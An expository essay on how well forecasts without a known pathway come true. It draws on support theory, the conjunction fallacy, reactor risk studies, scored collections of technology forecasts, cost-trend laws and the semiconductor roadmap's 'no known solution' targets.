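Suppose "natural causes" has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" has a support of 4. The judged probability of a natural death is then 60%. Mentioning heart disease and cancer reminds people of natural deaths and might raise the support for natural causes to 8, which gives 8/12, or about 67%. If the question instead lists car crashes, drownings and murders, the support for unnatural causes might rise to 6, and the probability of a natural death would fall to 50%. An enthusiast who lists ways of curing ageing and a critic who lists ways the treatments could fail can therefore move the same reader in opposite directions without telling the reader anything new.

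One objection is that people reasonably take a list as a hint, so when a researcher mentions cancer, they infer that cancer may be important. To test this, Tversky and Koehler had people take the last digit of their own phone number and estimate what percentage of couples have that many children. A phone number gives no information about family size, yet the average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

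Experts make the same error. In one experiment, physicians read about a patient and divided 100% probability among some possible diagnoses and "none of the above". Other physicians read the same case with three more diagnoses listed, including appendicitis. On average, the first group gave less probability to "none of the above" than the second group gave to the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" combined. *Medicine in words and numbers* found similar effects with three medical cases, whether people answered in words, in numbers or on a scale that combined them.

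*Surprisingly Rational* (2012) argues that random error could produce such patterns even if people otherwise followed probability theory. For example, someone might remember 100 deaths, of which 60 were natural (20 from heart disease, 20 from cancer and 20 from other natural causes), and misclassify one death in 20 each time she counts. When she counts natural deaths, she misses three of the 60 and wrongly includes two of the other 40, which gives 59. When she counts cancer deaths, she misses one of the 20 but wrongly includes four of the other 80, which gives 23. She also gets 23 for each of the other two kinds of natural death, so her counts for the three kinds add up to 69, ten more than her count for natural deaths as a whole. She would count 41 unnatural deaths, which together with the 59 natural deaths makes 100. This matches Tversky and Koehler's other finding that people's estimates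 for an event and its opposite usually add up to 100%.

Errors like hers inflate rare causes most, because there are so many other cases to mistake for them. This is a particular problem for long lists of unlikely routes, where it produces the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. If someone will not go below 1% for any route, however far-fetched, 100 independent routes give at least a 63% chance that one or more works.

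### How a story makes an event seem likelier

A forecast that adds a cause to an outcome can't be more probable than the outcome alone, but it can easily seem so. In April 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chances of various events in 1983 (*Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, 1983). Some estimated the chance of a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 2.2%. Others estimated the chance that an earthquake in California would cause a flood that drowned more than 1,000, and their average was 3.1%.

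That July the researchers put similar questions to 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group gave an average chance of 0.14% that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group gave 0.47% to a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a suspension. The forecasters gave the version with a pathway more than three times the probability of the one without.

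Each forecaster saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. The group with the bare question may not have thought of Poland, and so might have estimated too low. Or the story may have led the other group to estimate too high. Neither event happened in 1983, but since both estimates were below 1%, that is little evidence for one over the other.

Other experiments showed both versions to the same person. Tversky and Kahneman asked students whether a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had a heart attack and be over 55. The second can't be more likely, because it requires the first, but 58% chose it. When the researchers paired one man's heart attack with a different man's age, only 29% made the error. This suggests that the link between age and heart attacks, and not just the extra detail, misled many people.

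Adding a motive can make an event seem more likely, just as adding a cause can. Students read about a secretive businessman with a conviction for smuggling, then ranked possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. On average, students who saw "he killed one of his employees to prevent him from talking to the police" ranked it higher than other students ranked "he killed one of his employees". The students probably hadn't thought of this motive before they read it, or of the many others he might have had.

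The best-known example concerns Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Of 142 students, 85% wrongly said she was more likely to be a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. Practising physicians made the same kind of error about symptoms in 91% of cases on average. The error rate for Linda was lower when students chose which description to bet on (56%) and among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses (36%).

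According to *Why the Conjunction Effect Is Rarely a Fallacy*, there is no generally accepted explanation for these mistakes. One common view, it says, is that people misread the question, for instance by taking "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When Tversky and Kahneman checked for this with the physicians, 60 of the 62 they asked had understood that a patient with one symptom could also have others. Misreading may explain some of the errors about Linda, but it is a poor explanation of the medical ones.

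Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something is feasible, but that relying on them to estimate probabilities could be very misleading. Scenarios also favour outcomes that make a good story, such as a plan succeeding in five likely steps. The same plan could fail in dozens of unlikely ways, none of which makes much of a story, so failure seems less probable than it is.

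A vivid pathway can make a forecast seem more likely, and these results are a reason to distrust that increase until someone has checked the pathway's steps. One safeguard is to estimate how likely the outcome is before reading about the pathway, and afterwards to ask which facts in the account were new.

### When listing pathways lowers an estimate

Unpacking doesn't always raise an estimate. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (2009) describes a 2004 finding that people gave death from disease a lower probability when the question spelled it out as death from pneumonia or from "diabetes, cirrhosis and other diseases" than when it just said "disease". The named diseases aren't the first causes of death that come to mind, so they may have drawn attention away from heart disease and cancer.

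Support theory in its original form doesn't allow for this, since listing examples should only add support. Idson, Krantz and colleagues extended the theory in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* after finding that people's estimates for the parts sometimes added up to more than their estimate for the whole and sometimes to less. Weak examples can therefore be worse for an advocate than none. Someone who defends "it will find a way" by listing three far-fetched ways may leave readers more doubtful than before.

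Listing pathways can also lower an estimate when each is given a small probability. Karmarkar and Kupor found this in 13 experiments published in 2023 and called it the unlikelihood effect. In one experiment, people read that everyone had a 58% chance of a flea bite that would cause an infection. Some then read that one kind of flea was responsible for the whole 58%, while others read that seven kinds were each responsible for between 7% and 10%. Both groups rated how likely people were to get the infection on an unnumbered slider, and those who had read about seven kinds chose lower positions. Karmarkar and Kupor thought that so many small numbers made the infection seem unlikely.

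In *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect*, Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed these experiments. In most of them, the majority of people gave answers close to the correct one, but a minority gave very low answers that pulled the average down. The researchers then repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. The unlikelihood effect was strong among people who didn't mention the 58% and absent among those who did. Some people had averaged the small percentages instead of adding them.

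If the problem was arithmetic, help with arithmetic should fix it. Ingendahl and colleagues found that a pie chart of the flea percentages made the effect much weaker. The effect disappeared when people first solved a similar problem, in which they added up the shares of a town's residents who owned different makes of car.

The effect was harder to remove in other scenarios. In one, people read that a lack of vitamin B12 harms the immune system by affecting any of 21 proteins, each in 2% to 8% of people. The percentages added up to 96%, but the text didn't give the total. A pie chart reduced the effect but left most of it. In another scenario there were only two causes, with probabilities of 46% and 40%, and the text did give the total of 86%. Practice with a sum again weakened the effect without removing it. So the effect is real, but bad arithmetic explains a good part of it, and something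 else may explain the rest.

The unlikelihood effect is more compatible with the earlier experiments than it seems, because the participants had different tasks. The students judging cars and causes of death had to estimate the probabilities themselves, and a list reminded them of causes they might have overlooked. The people judging fleas were given the probabilities and only had to combine them. A list of routes without numbers may therefore raise a reader's estimate, while the same list with a small probability beside each route may lower it. An author who gives such numbers should also give the total probability.

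### Reactors, dams and accidents nobody listed

Engineers face the same problem when they estimate the risk of an accident that has rarely or never happened. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400), which estimated the probability that a reactor's core would melt. Such a study lists the sequences of events that could melt the core. It assigns each step a probability given the earlier steps, multiplies the probabilities in each sequence, and adds up the results.

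Suppose a cooling pipe breaks once in every 1,000 reactor-years, where a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year. If the emergency cooling fails in one out of 100 such breaks, this sequence melts a core once in every 100,000 reactor-years. Analysts add that figure to those for the other sequences on their list, so the total leaves out any sequence that nobody thought of.

In 1978 a review group known as the Lewis Committee praised the study's advances but wrote that "we are certain that the error bands are understated", though it could not say by how much. It blamed inadequate data, poor statistics and inconsistent handling of uncertainty in the calculations. The committee was criticizing the study's claimed precision, and wider error bands would have allowed for a lower risk as well as a higher one.

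Slovic and colleagues were not surprised, because the study had set its bounds by a method that made people overconfident in experiments. When people give a range they consider 98% likely to contain some quantity, the true value falls outside it 20% to 50% of the time. Experts can do just as badly. Hynes and Vanmarcke asked seven internationally known engineers how high an embankment could get before its clay foundation failed. Each engineer gave a range that was supposed to have a 50% chance of containing the answer, and all seven ranges missed it. If each range had really had a 50% chance, and the errors were independent, all seven would have missed less than 1% of the time.

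A list of possible failures can miss a single event that disables several systems at once. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama damaged all five of a reactor's emergency core cooling systems, because the electrical cables that controlled them ran close together. If five independent systems each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all five fail is 1 in 10 billion. If one fire can disable all of them, the chance is at least as high as the chance of that fire. An analyst who listed all five systems and correctly estimated how often each one failed, but overlooked the possibility of such a fire, could have underestimated the risk by a factor of thousands or more.

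At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators repeatedly misdiagnosed what was wrong with the reactor and took the wrong actions. Slovic and colleagues blame poor training and a badly designed control room, and cite the accident as an example of experts failing to consider how human error affects technology. Human errors are hard to list in advance because, unlike a valve, which can be open or closed, a confused operator can do almost anything, including switching off equipment that is working properly.

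Slovic and colleagues also mention the DC-10 airliner, whose designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital controls. They chose these cases as examples of failure, so the cases show that experts sometimes miss important pathways, but not how often. A fair estimate of how often would also have to count the many systems that ran for decades without an unexpected accident.

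About 1 in 300 new dams failed when the reservoir was first filled. That figure comes from counting failures, so it includes every cause, whether or not anyone had thought of it, and needs no separate allowance for "some other way". Engineers at the Teton Dam in Idaho were certain that they had solved the serious problems that came up during construction, but the dam collapsed in 1976. The base rate was already available, although engineers didn't usually calculate a probability of failure for new dams.

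Severe reactor accidents are much rarer, so a count of them gives a less reliable rate. Suppose a study predicts one severe accident in 10,000 reactor-years, and one happens within the first 500. If the prediction was right, the chance of at least one accident in that time was about 5%. If the true rate was ten times higher, the chance was about 39%. Someone who had given the higher rate a 10% chance of being correct, and the study's rate 90%, should now raise the 10% to about 47%. That is a big change for one accident, but the study is still slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Even if the study was wrong, someone would have to compare the steps of the accident with the study's list to find out whether the analysts missed the sequence or gave it too low a probability, because the count alone can't show which happened.

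## What scored collections of technology forecasts show

Several groups of researchers have checked which old technology forecasts came true. None of the collections described here includes a comparison between forecasts that specified a pathway and forecasts that didn't, so they can't be used to measure directly whether forecasts with a pathway come true more often. Most record the forecaster's method, which is only a rough guide to whether the forecast specified a pathway. Someone who extends a trend line usually specifies no steps, and someone who builds a model of the world economy specifies some, but an expert's opinion may rest on a detailed plan or on a hunch.

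### Whether something will happen and when

Fye and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, checked about 300 forecasts. A forecast succeeded if the event came early or late by no more than 30% of the predicted time span, so an event predicted in 1990 for 2000 had to happen between 1997 and 2003. About 38% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those looking further ahead did. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule gave them wider windows, 12 years for a 20-year forecast compared with little more than one year for a two-year forecast.

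Fye and colleagues coded each forecast for nine attributes. According to the website New Space Economy, these included the type of technology, its maturity and its complexity, but not whether the forecaster had described any steps. Only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference. Forecasts based on quantitative methods were the most accurate, but the events that experts forecast were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, while quantitative methods are best for predicting when.

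A later study by the same firm points against this finding, which would otherwise be a reason to trust an expert's feeling that a problem is solvable. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, extracted 769 forecasts from 16 reports published between 1964 and 2000, all looking at least ten years ahead. The subjects included population, energy and the economy as well as technology. She and her team verified 435, dropped 12 with extreme errors, and applied the same 30% rule. The table omits two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each. Its last column, calculated from her counts, gives the share of events that had happened at all, however early or late.

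| Method | Forecasts | Happened near the predicted date | Happened at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% |
| Experts' opinions | 58 | 17% | 33% |

In this table, the experts did worst on both counts. However, nearly all of their forecasts came from a single RAND report of 1964, so their results may reflect that report more than experts in general. Some of its forecasts were also hard to grade. One was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type personal weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942. All the qualitative trend forecasts also came from one document, a NASA report on space technology. With so few documents, nobody can separate the effect of a method from that of the subject or the authors.

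Mullins estimated that someone picking dates at random would succeed 21% of the time. The trend forecasts, models and scenarios did comfortably better than that, while the experts succeeded 17% of the time. Her test showed only that the experts were not clearly worse than random guessing, so it doesn't support her conclusion that every method beat guessing.

The models come closest in this study to forecasts with a causal account, and they did no better than trends. Their lower success rate could easily be due to chance, and when the predicted events did happen, both methods missed the date by about five years on average. Scenarios, which tell a story about how the future unfolds, did significantly worse than quantitative trends. These results don't support the idea that a causal account of any kind improves a forecast, but they are weak evidence because a model of the world economy is very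 different from a plan for building a machine. The study also couldn't have tested the idea properly, because its rules excluded causal forecasts, and Mullins set aside eight that were either causal or too vague to assess.

Mullins also found no decline in accuracy as forecasts looked further ahead. Those looking more than 20 years ahead succeeded 37% of the time, about as often as ten-year forecasts. The long-term technology forecasts she scored also had a 37% success rate, compared with the 14% that Fye and colleagues found under the same rule. The most likely reason is that the two studies used different documents. The Open Philanthropy Project, which funded Mullins's study, had picked its reports partly for their analytical rigour. A base rate for "long-term technology forecasts" can therefore more than double depending on whose forecasts it includes.

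Mullins also found that long-term forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. This seems to contradict the common impression, also found in the blog post *Futurism's Track Record*, that futurists are too optimistic about dates. But the finding covers only events that have happened, and more than 40% of the forecasts in Mullins's final sample had not come true. If some of those events are merely overdue, the forecasters were more optimistic than the finding suggests.

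### How a study can reach 76%

Military forecasts seem to have done far better. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 forecasts for the year 2020 from five sources written between 1991 and 2000, including an adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior US Army scientists graded the forecasts from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76.

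The scoring rule explains much of the difference from Fye and colleagues' 14%. A forecast counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone in any country had built a system and qualified it in tests, was selling one, or was using one experimentally. It didn't matter how early this happened or whether any army had adopted the system. A 25-year forecast that came true after ten years therefore counted as a success, though it would fail under the 30% rule.

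Within this study, the result also depends on the scoring rule. The share of forecasts counted as right is 81% if a forecast has to score at least half, 73% if it has to score more than half, and 89% if it only has to point to a field where research has advanced and continues. *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?* (2025), Kott and Perconti's summary for the NATO Defense College, gives the accuracy as "76% or better", which leaves out the 73%.

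Accuracy also varied widely by subject. Forecasts about sensors, computing and communications averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and armour averaged 0.65. Within these groups, forecasts about sensors scored 0.95, and those about weapons fired at visible targets scored only 0.50. One forecaster expected aircraft to carry lasers that could destroy other aircraft, while another expected no laser weapons on aircraft.

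Kott and Perconti came close to being able to test whether specifying a pathway makes a forecast more accurate. Many of their sources had named something a prediction depended on, such as that a technology would arrive "if sufficient progress is made in research Z". The researchers removed these conditions and graded only the claim that the technology would be available by 2020. This made grading simpler, but the scores can't be used to tell whether forecasters who knew what their predictions depended on did better than those who didn't.

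The study also doesn't count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, so a forecaster could get a perfect score by predicting three obvious things correctly, even if they missed everything important.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002) asked eight experts to grade each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average grade was at least "Okay", the second-best.

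Kahn and Wiener had been much more confident than that. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers their confidence from a second list in the same book, of 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. The 100 innovations on the main list were supposed to be more likely, so each should have had a probability above 83%. Muehlhauser thinks Kahn and Wiener really expected 90–95% of them to come true, although they also wrote that they weren't trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

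The list is useful because its forecasts varied so much in accuracy. The best-rated included widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to people's homes. The worst included human hibernation lasting for months and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were right, compared with less than half in every other field. Albright attributes this to the fact that computers and communications had already been getting better and cheaper for years by 1967, so forecasters could expect those trends to continue.

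This suggests that the successful forecasts had a trend behind them but not a pathway, since nobody in 1967 could have described how engineers would make the chips of 2000. But this explanation was proposed after the results were known, and computing may have been easier to forecast for some other reason. Kott and Perconti, who found a similar gap between information technology and other fields, call the reasons "far from obvious".

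### How 86% becomes 7%

Two published scores of Ray Kurzweil's predictions differ widely. The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions since the 1990s had been correct and another 12 "essentially correct", meaning off by a year or two, for a total of 86%. The programmer Dan Luu graded 59 predictions from the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited and found four correct, or 7%.

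Counting predictions that were off by a year or two as correct explains little of the gap, because Diamandis's figure would still be 78% without those 12 near misses. Most of the gap comes from how strictly the grader reads each prediction. Kurzweil predicted that by 2009 people would use personal computers the size of rings, pins, credit cards and books. Luu marked this as wrong because only the book-sized ones had arrived. A generous grader might call it correct because computers had become small and portable. Under a strict reading, even good forecasters do badly on predictions with several parts. If each of four independent parts has a 70% chance of coming true, the chance that all four do is 24%.

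Scores also depend on deadlines. Luu marked Kurzweil's predictions of translating telephones and of machines that help blind people read and find their way around as wrong because the technology didn't work well enough in 2010. Phones now do all of this. Kurzweil's predictions were therefore useful evidence that these products were possible, but a company that relied on them to plan sales for 2010 would have lost money.

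Another problem is that scores count all correct predictions equally. Luu found that Kurzweil's correct predictions tended to be dull, for example that the world economy would not collapse by 2019 and that cochlear implants would be widely used. These don't depend on his theory of accelerating progress, so they are little evidence for his bolder claims. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning all 23 of his public bets, mostly by betting against people who expected something dramatic. That is an excellent record, but a forecaster who uses this approach will almost never predict a major invention before it is nearly certain.

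Even a single set of ratings can produce different scores, depending on how they are combined. Stuart Armstrong had volunteers rate 105 of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019. About 12% of the individual ratings were "true". When Luu averaged the ratings for each prediction, only three of the 105 predictions, about 3%, came out closest to "true".

### Big ideas and detailed knowledge

Luu also reviewed other well-known futurists, picking them from a Wikipedia list to avoid selecting for success. The physicist Michio Kaku scored 3% on the roughly half of his book *Visions* that Luu read, and the business writer Patrick Dixon scored 10%. Several others made predictions too vague to score.

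According to Luu, the futurists who did badly tended to apply one or two big ideas to everything. Kurzweil relied on exponential growth and Kaku on quantum physics. Kaku expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020, partly because he didn't think of them as quantum devices. Pessimists made the same mistake. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did, and he later extended the period to "the 1970s and 1980s".

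A big idea of this kind can look like a mechanism without explaining how any particular problem would be solved. "Computing power grows exponentially, so computers will solve it" has a cause and an effect, but the reasoning is the same for every problem. Luu borrows the term "panacea thinking" for this. Many futurists writing before the 1980s assumed that computers would solve any problem involving thought or the allocation of resources. As a counterexample, Luu cites the shortage of American construction workers after the 2008 housing crash. Fast computers neither prevented nor fixed the shortage, because a lack of computing power hadn't caused it.

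The forecasters Luu admired knew their subjects in detail. In 2004, Steve Yegge, a software engineer, made nine gradable predictions about computing and got 4.5 of them right, or 50%. In memos from the 1990s, Microsoft executives foresaw that the web browser would become a more important platform than any operating system. They also described full pathways by which Microsoft could fail to control it, some of which happened.

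This is the most direct evidence in any of these reviews that a good causal account helps, but the comparison is very uneven. Luu took the futurists from a list made by others, found that all of them had done poorly, and then picked the successful forecasters from memory. Luu admits that this may introduce bias. People remember forecasters who turned out to be right and forget equally knowledgeable ones who turned out to be wrong. Yegge's predictions also mostly looked only five to ten years ahead, and nine predictions is a very small sample. The Microsoft memos had no dates, so Luu couldn't score them the same way. Inside knowledge wasn't enough either. Steve Ballmer of Microsoft had plenty of it when he said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would gain a significant share of the market.

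Luu's grading also shows that a forecast can be right while its pathway is wrong. Dixon predicted in 1998 that people who were serious about protecting their data would back it up online, because a backup would otherwise take thousands of floppy disks. Disks with far more room were already common. Luu gave credit for forecasts like this, and says that a strict reading would lower the futurists' scores further. Dixon also made the opposite mistake. He was roughly right that phone lines were getting cheaper, but he concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, and people bought mobile phones instead.

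### A car without an engine

Gerard O'Neill, a physicist who promoted space colonies, argued in the early 1980s that a forecaster can predict an invention without knowing how it will work. Luu reports that O'Neill gave the example of cars, which someone could safely have predicted before the internal combustion engine was invented, because steam would also have worked. O'Neill thought that no one could reasonably have predicted radio or television.

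O'Neill's example is good, but it supports a narrower claim than it seems to. The forecaster in the story doesn't know which engine will win, but knows of at least one, the steam engine, that could move a carriage. The forecaster therefore has a workable pathway, even if one part is inferior, and a better engine would only improve the odds. A prediction that a superintelligence will cure ageing has no comparable fallback.

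Luu found that every one of O'Neill's own predictions that had come due was wrong, although there were only a few. O'Neill expected satellites to beam energy to Earth by 2000, many space colonies by about 2010, and interstellar probes by 2025. He also thought that a fleet of reusable spacecraft from the 1990s, much smaller than the world's airliner fleet, could carry several hundred million people a year into space and back.

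O'Neill had noticed that earlier futurists underestimated spaceflight, so he predicted more of it. But Luu doesn't think he ever explained convincingly why his forecasts were like the car and not like the radio. There may be many ways to build a space colony, but they all need cheap transport into orbit. The forecasts that depended on it all failed when it didn't arrive on time.

### Trends as forecasting rules

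A measured trend is the strongest kind of prediction without a pathway, because anyone can test it on past data. Two rules have had the most testing. The first is Wright's law, after the engineer Theodore Wright, who in 1936 studied how the cost of making aeroplanes fell as factories made more of them:

*C* = *C*₁*x*⁻ᵇ

Here *x* is the number of units ever made, *C*₁ is the cost of the first unit, and *b* measures how fast the cost falls. Each time total production doubles, the cost is multiplied by 2⁻ᵇ. If *b* is 0.32, every doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. Ten doublings, or about a thousand times as many units, cut the cost to about 11% of what it was.

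The second rule is a general form of Moore's law, in which cost falls by the same percentage every year:

*C* = *C*₀*e*⁻ᵐᵗ

Here *C*₀ is today's cost, *t* is the number of years from now and *m* is the rate of decline. The two rules agree whenever production grows exponentially. If production grows at a rate *g*, cost falls at the rate *bg* under Wright's law, so *m* = *bg*. For example, if production doubles every two years and each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, the cost falls by about 11% a year under either rule. The rules disagree if production speeds up or stalls. If a government pays for extra solar panels, prices should fall faster under Wright's law, but not under Moore's.

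Nagy, Farmer, Bui and Trancik tested Wright's law and Moore's law in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using cost and production figures for 62 technologies. They fitted each rule to the data up to a past year and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best and Moore's law came close behind, largely because production had tended to grow exponentially. Neither rule requires the forecaster to know what the next improvement will be.

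In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Farmer and Lafond used 53 technologies to work out how wrong such forecasts are likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk, which falls by some average amount each year plus or minus a random shock. A forecaster then faces two sources of error. Future shocks add up, and the average itself is only an estimate from *n* past years. If shocks in different years are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, the variance of the error after *t* years is roughly:

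σ²(*t* + *t*²/*n*)

With ten years of data and yearly shocks of about 10%, a typical forecast error is a factor of about 1.6 after ten years and about 2.2 after 20. Farmer and Lafond's full model also allows shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated, and its predicted errors matched the historical ones well. Forecasters can use it to estimate how uncertain a trend forecast is, which they can't do with a hunch.

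Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadón compared rules like these with experts' estimates of energy costs in a 2021 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Both the rules and the experts gave ranges that should have had a 90% chance of containing the later cost, and the rules' ranges contained it much more often. Nearly all the forecasts, though, underestimated how far costs would fall. The experts presumably knew a lot about how solar cells and batteries work that the rules left out. Either that knowledge didn't help them predict costs, or they were too sure of it.

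Trend forecasts can still go badly wrong if the forecaster picks the wrong curve. In *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023) searched for studies that extrapolated technology trends and tested the results on held-back data. Only 25 of 5,498 search results met all the review's conditions, and no method has been generally accepted as the best. Kurzweil fitted a curve to the history of computing and concluded that growth was itself accelerating, but the curve bent upward partly because of one very old data point from before silicon chips. According to Luu, undergraduate courses were already teaching why improvement would probably slow. Knowing the mechanism would have led to a better forecast in this case than knowing only the curve.

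The tests also cover only technologies that people were already making, since a product has no cost history before then. They show how quickly solar panels are likely to get cheaper, but not how often a technology that nobody has built can be built. For ageing, the nearest thing to a long data series is life expectancy. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that it was rising by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would rise by more than a year every year, so people's remaining years would stop running out. Luu found that the rise at the time was about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and that the rate had been steady or slowing. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. If the American trend of 2001 continued, it would add about 20 years in a century. A cure for ageing would break that trend, so the good record of trend forecasts doesn't support predicting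 one.

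## The chip industry's forecasts marked "no known solution"

Collections of old forecasts rarely record whether the forecasters knew how their predictions would come true. One exception is the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), in which the chip industry published targets up to 15 years ahead and coloured a target red if nobody knew how to manufacture a chip that met it.

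### What the colours meant

The US Semiconductor Industry Association organised the first roadmap in 1992, and industry groups in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998. HPCwire reported that the 2015 edition would be the last. The 2001 edition is especially useful for checking long forecasts because the dates for all its targets have passed. About 839 volunteers from chip makers, suppliers, universities and research institutes contributed to it. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2001 Edition Executive Summary* (2001) lists what engineers would have to achieve by various dates up to 2016 for chips to keep improving at the pace of Moore's law.

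White meant manufacturers had a solution and were optimising it. Yellow meant they knew of one but still had to develop it. Red meant "manufacturable solutions are not known".

Red marked targets with no known solution, but a solution counted as known only if factories could use it and the experts had reasonable confidence in it. Laboratories often had several candidates that fell short of this standard. A red target therefore often had a rough pathway, which is more specific than the claim that "it will find a way."

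The editors thought that red targets fell into two groups. For some, the experts agreed that the industry would eventually meet the target, perhaps late, but had little confidence in any proposed solution. For others, they agreed that the industry never would, because progress would end or a workaround would make the target irrelevant. In the first group, the experts were making something close to a prediction without a pathway. Both groups were coloured red, so a red cell shows that a solution was missing but not whether the experts expected anyone to find one.

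### The Red Brick Wall

Engineers called the red part of the tables the Red Brick Wall. The 1999 edition placed it at features of about 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre) and warned that it could block further shrinking by 2005. Two years later, the experts thought the industry could reach it as early as 2003. The wall seems to have moved closer mainly because chips were shrinking faster than planned.

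Chip features kept shrinking well below 100 nm. Later publications let us check this and several other targets from 2001. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2013 Edition IRC Overview* (2013) gives feature sizes, and the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0 2015 Edition More Moore* (2015) covers voltage and flash memory. In *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap*, Andrew Kahng, who co-chaired the roadmap's design group, describes what happened to clock speeds. *Looking to the Future*, an article about the final edition, covers wafers, the silicon discs on which manufacturers make chips.

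In the table, half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense repeating pattern on the chip. DRAM is a computer's working memory. Clock speed is how many billion steps a processor takes each second (GHz).

| Target in the 2001 edition | Due | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRAM half-pitch of 45 nm | 2010 | Probably met, at about 40 nm | Estimate from ITRS, 2013 edition |
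| DRAM half-pitch of 32 nm | 2013 | Met, at 28 nm | ITRS, 2013 edition |
| DRAM half-pitch of 22 nm | 2016 | On course in 2013; flash memory had reached 16 nm by 2015 | ITRS, 2013 edition; ITRS, 2015 edition |
| Processor half-pitch of 45 nm | 2010 | Met, at 40 nm | ITRS, 2013 edition |
| Processor half-pitch of 32 nm | 2013 | Missed, still at 40 nm | ITRS, 2013 edition |
| Clock speeds of 11.5, 19.3 and 28.8 GHz | 2010, 2013 and 2016 | All missed; speeds were already levelling off by 2007 | Kahng |
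| Supply voltage of 0.4 V | 2016 | Missed; engineers were still struggling to get down to 0.6 V in 2015 | ITRS, 2015 edition |
| 450 mm wafers in high-volume production | 2013 | Missed; leading chips still used 300 mm wafers in 2016 | *Looking to the Future* |

The 2010 DRAM estimate works back from 28 nm in 2013, assuming the half-pitch shrank by 30% in three years, the roadmap's usual pace. The 2013 edition's forecasts of 24 nm for 2015 and 20 nm for 2017 imply about 22 nm in 2016.

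Scoring the processor targets by the names of chip generations would make the forecasts look more accurate. The 2013 edition lists that year's generation as "14 nm", although its half-pitch was 40 nm.

The foreword to the 2001 edition says that most of the red areas began within five years. The text also describes what was missing for several later targets. Optical lithography, which prints patterns with light, was not good enough for features of 45 nm and below. It was "far from clear" whether the usual way of growing silicon crystals could produce affordable 450 mm wafers. And within 15 years the fastest processors would need 25 times as much power as their packages could handle. The industry overcame the lithography problem, at least for memory, but not the other two.

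### How features kept shrinking

A transistor is a switch in which a voltage on the gate lets current flow through a channel underneath. A thin insulating layer separates the gate from the channel. This layer got thinner as transistors shrank, and by 2001 it was less than 2 nm thick in some chips. At that thickness, current leaked through it even when the transistor was supposed to be off.

Engineers already had an idea for fixing this. A material with a higher dielectric constant ("high-κ") could be thicker and still give the gate the same control over the channel. The 2001 edition suggested that low-power chips might need such a material by around 2005. Work had begun in the mid-1990s, but finding a suitable combination took a lot of trial and error. Intel launched its first chips with the new gates in 2007, and the gates were in wide use by 2013.

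Engineers also changed the transistor's shape. In the FinFET, the channel stands up like a fin and the gate wraps around it, which gives the gate better control. The 2001 edition projected that manufacturers might adopt such designs by about 2007. The roadmap later moved the date to 2015, but companies announced production in 2011. Even when engineers could describe the solution, they predicted its timing poorly.

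Printing the patterns was perhaps the most instructive case, because the solution the experts had proposed was late and another one worked. The smallest half-pitch that a single exposure can print is roughly:

*h* = λ / (4 × NA)

Here λ is the wavelength of the light and NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. The 2001 edition called for new methods, such as extreme ultraviolet light (EUV) or beams of electrons. EUV has a wavelength of 13.5 nm, but in 2013 it still lacked light sources that were powerful enough and defect-free masks, the templates for the patterns.

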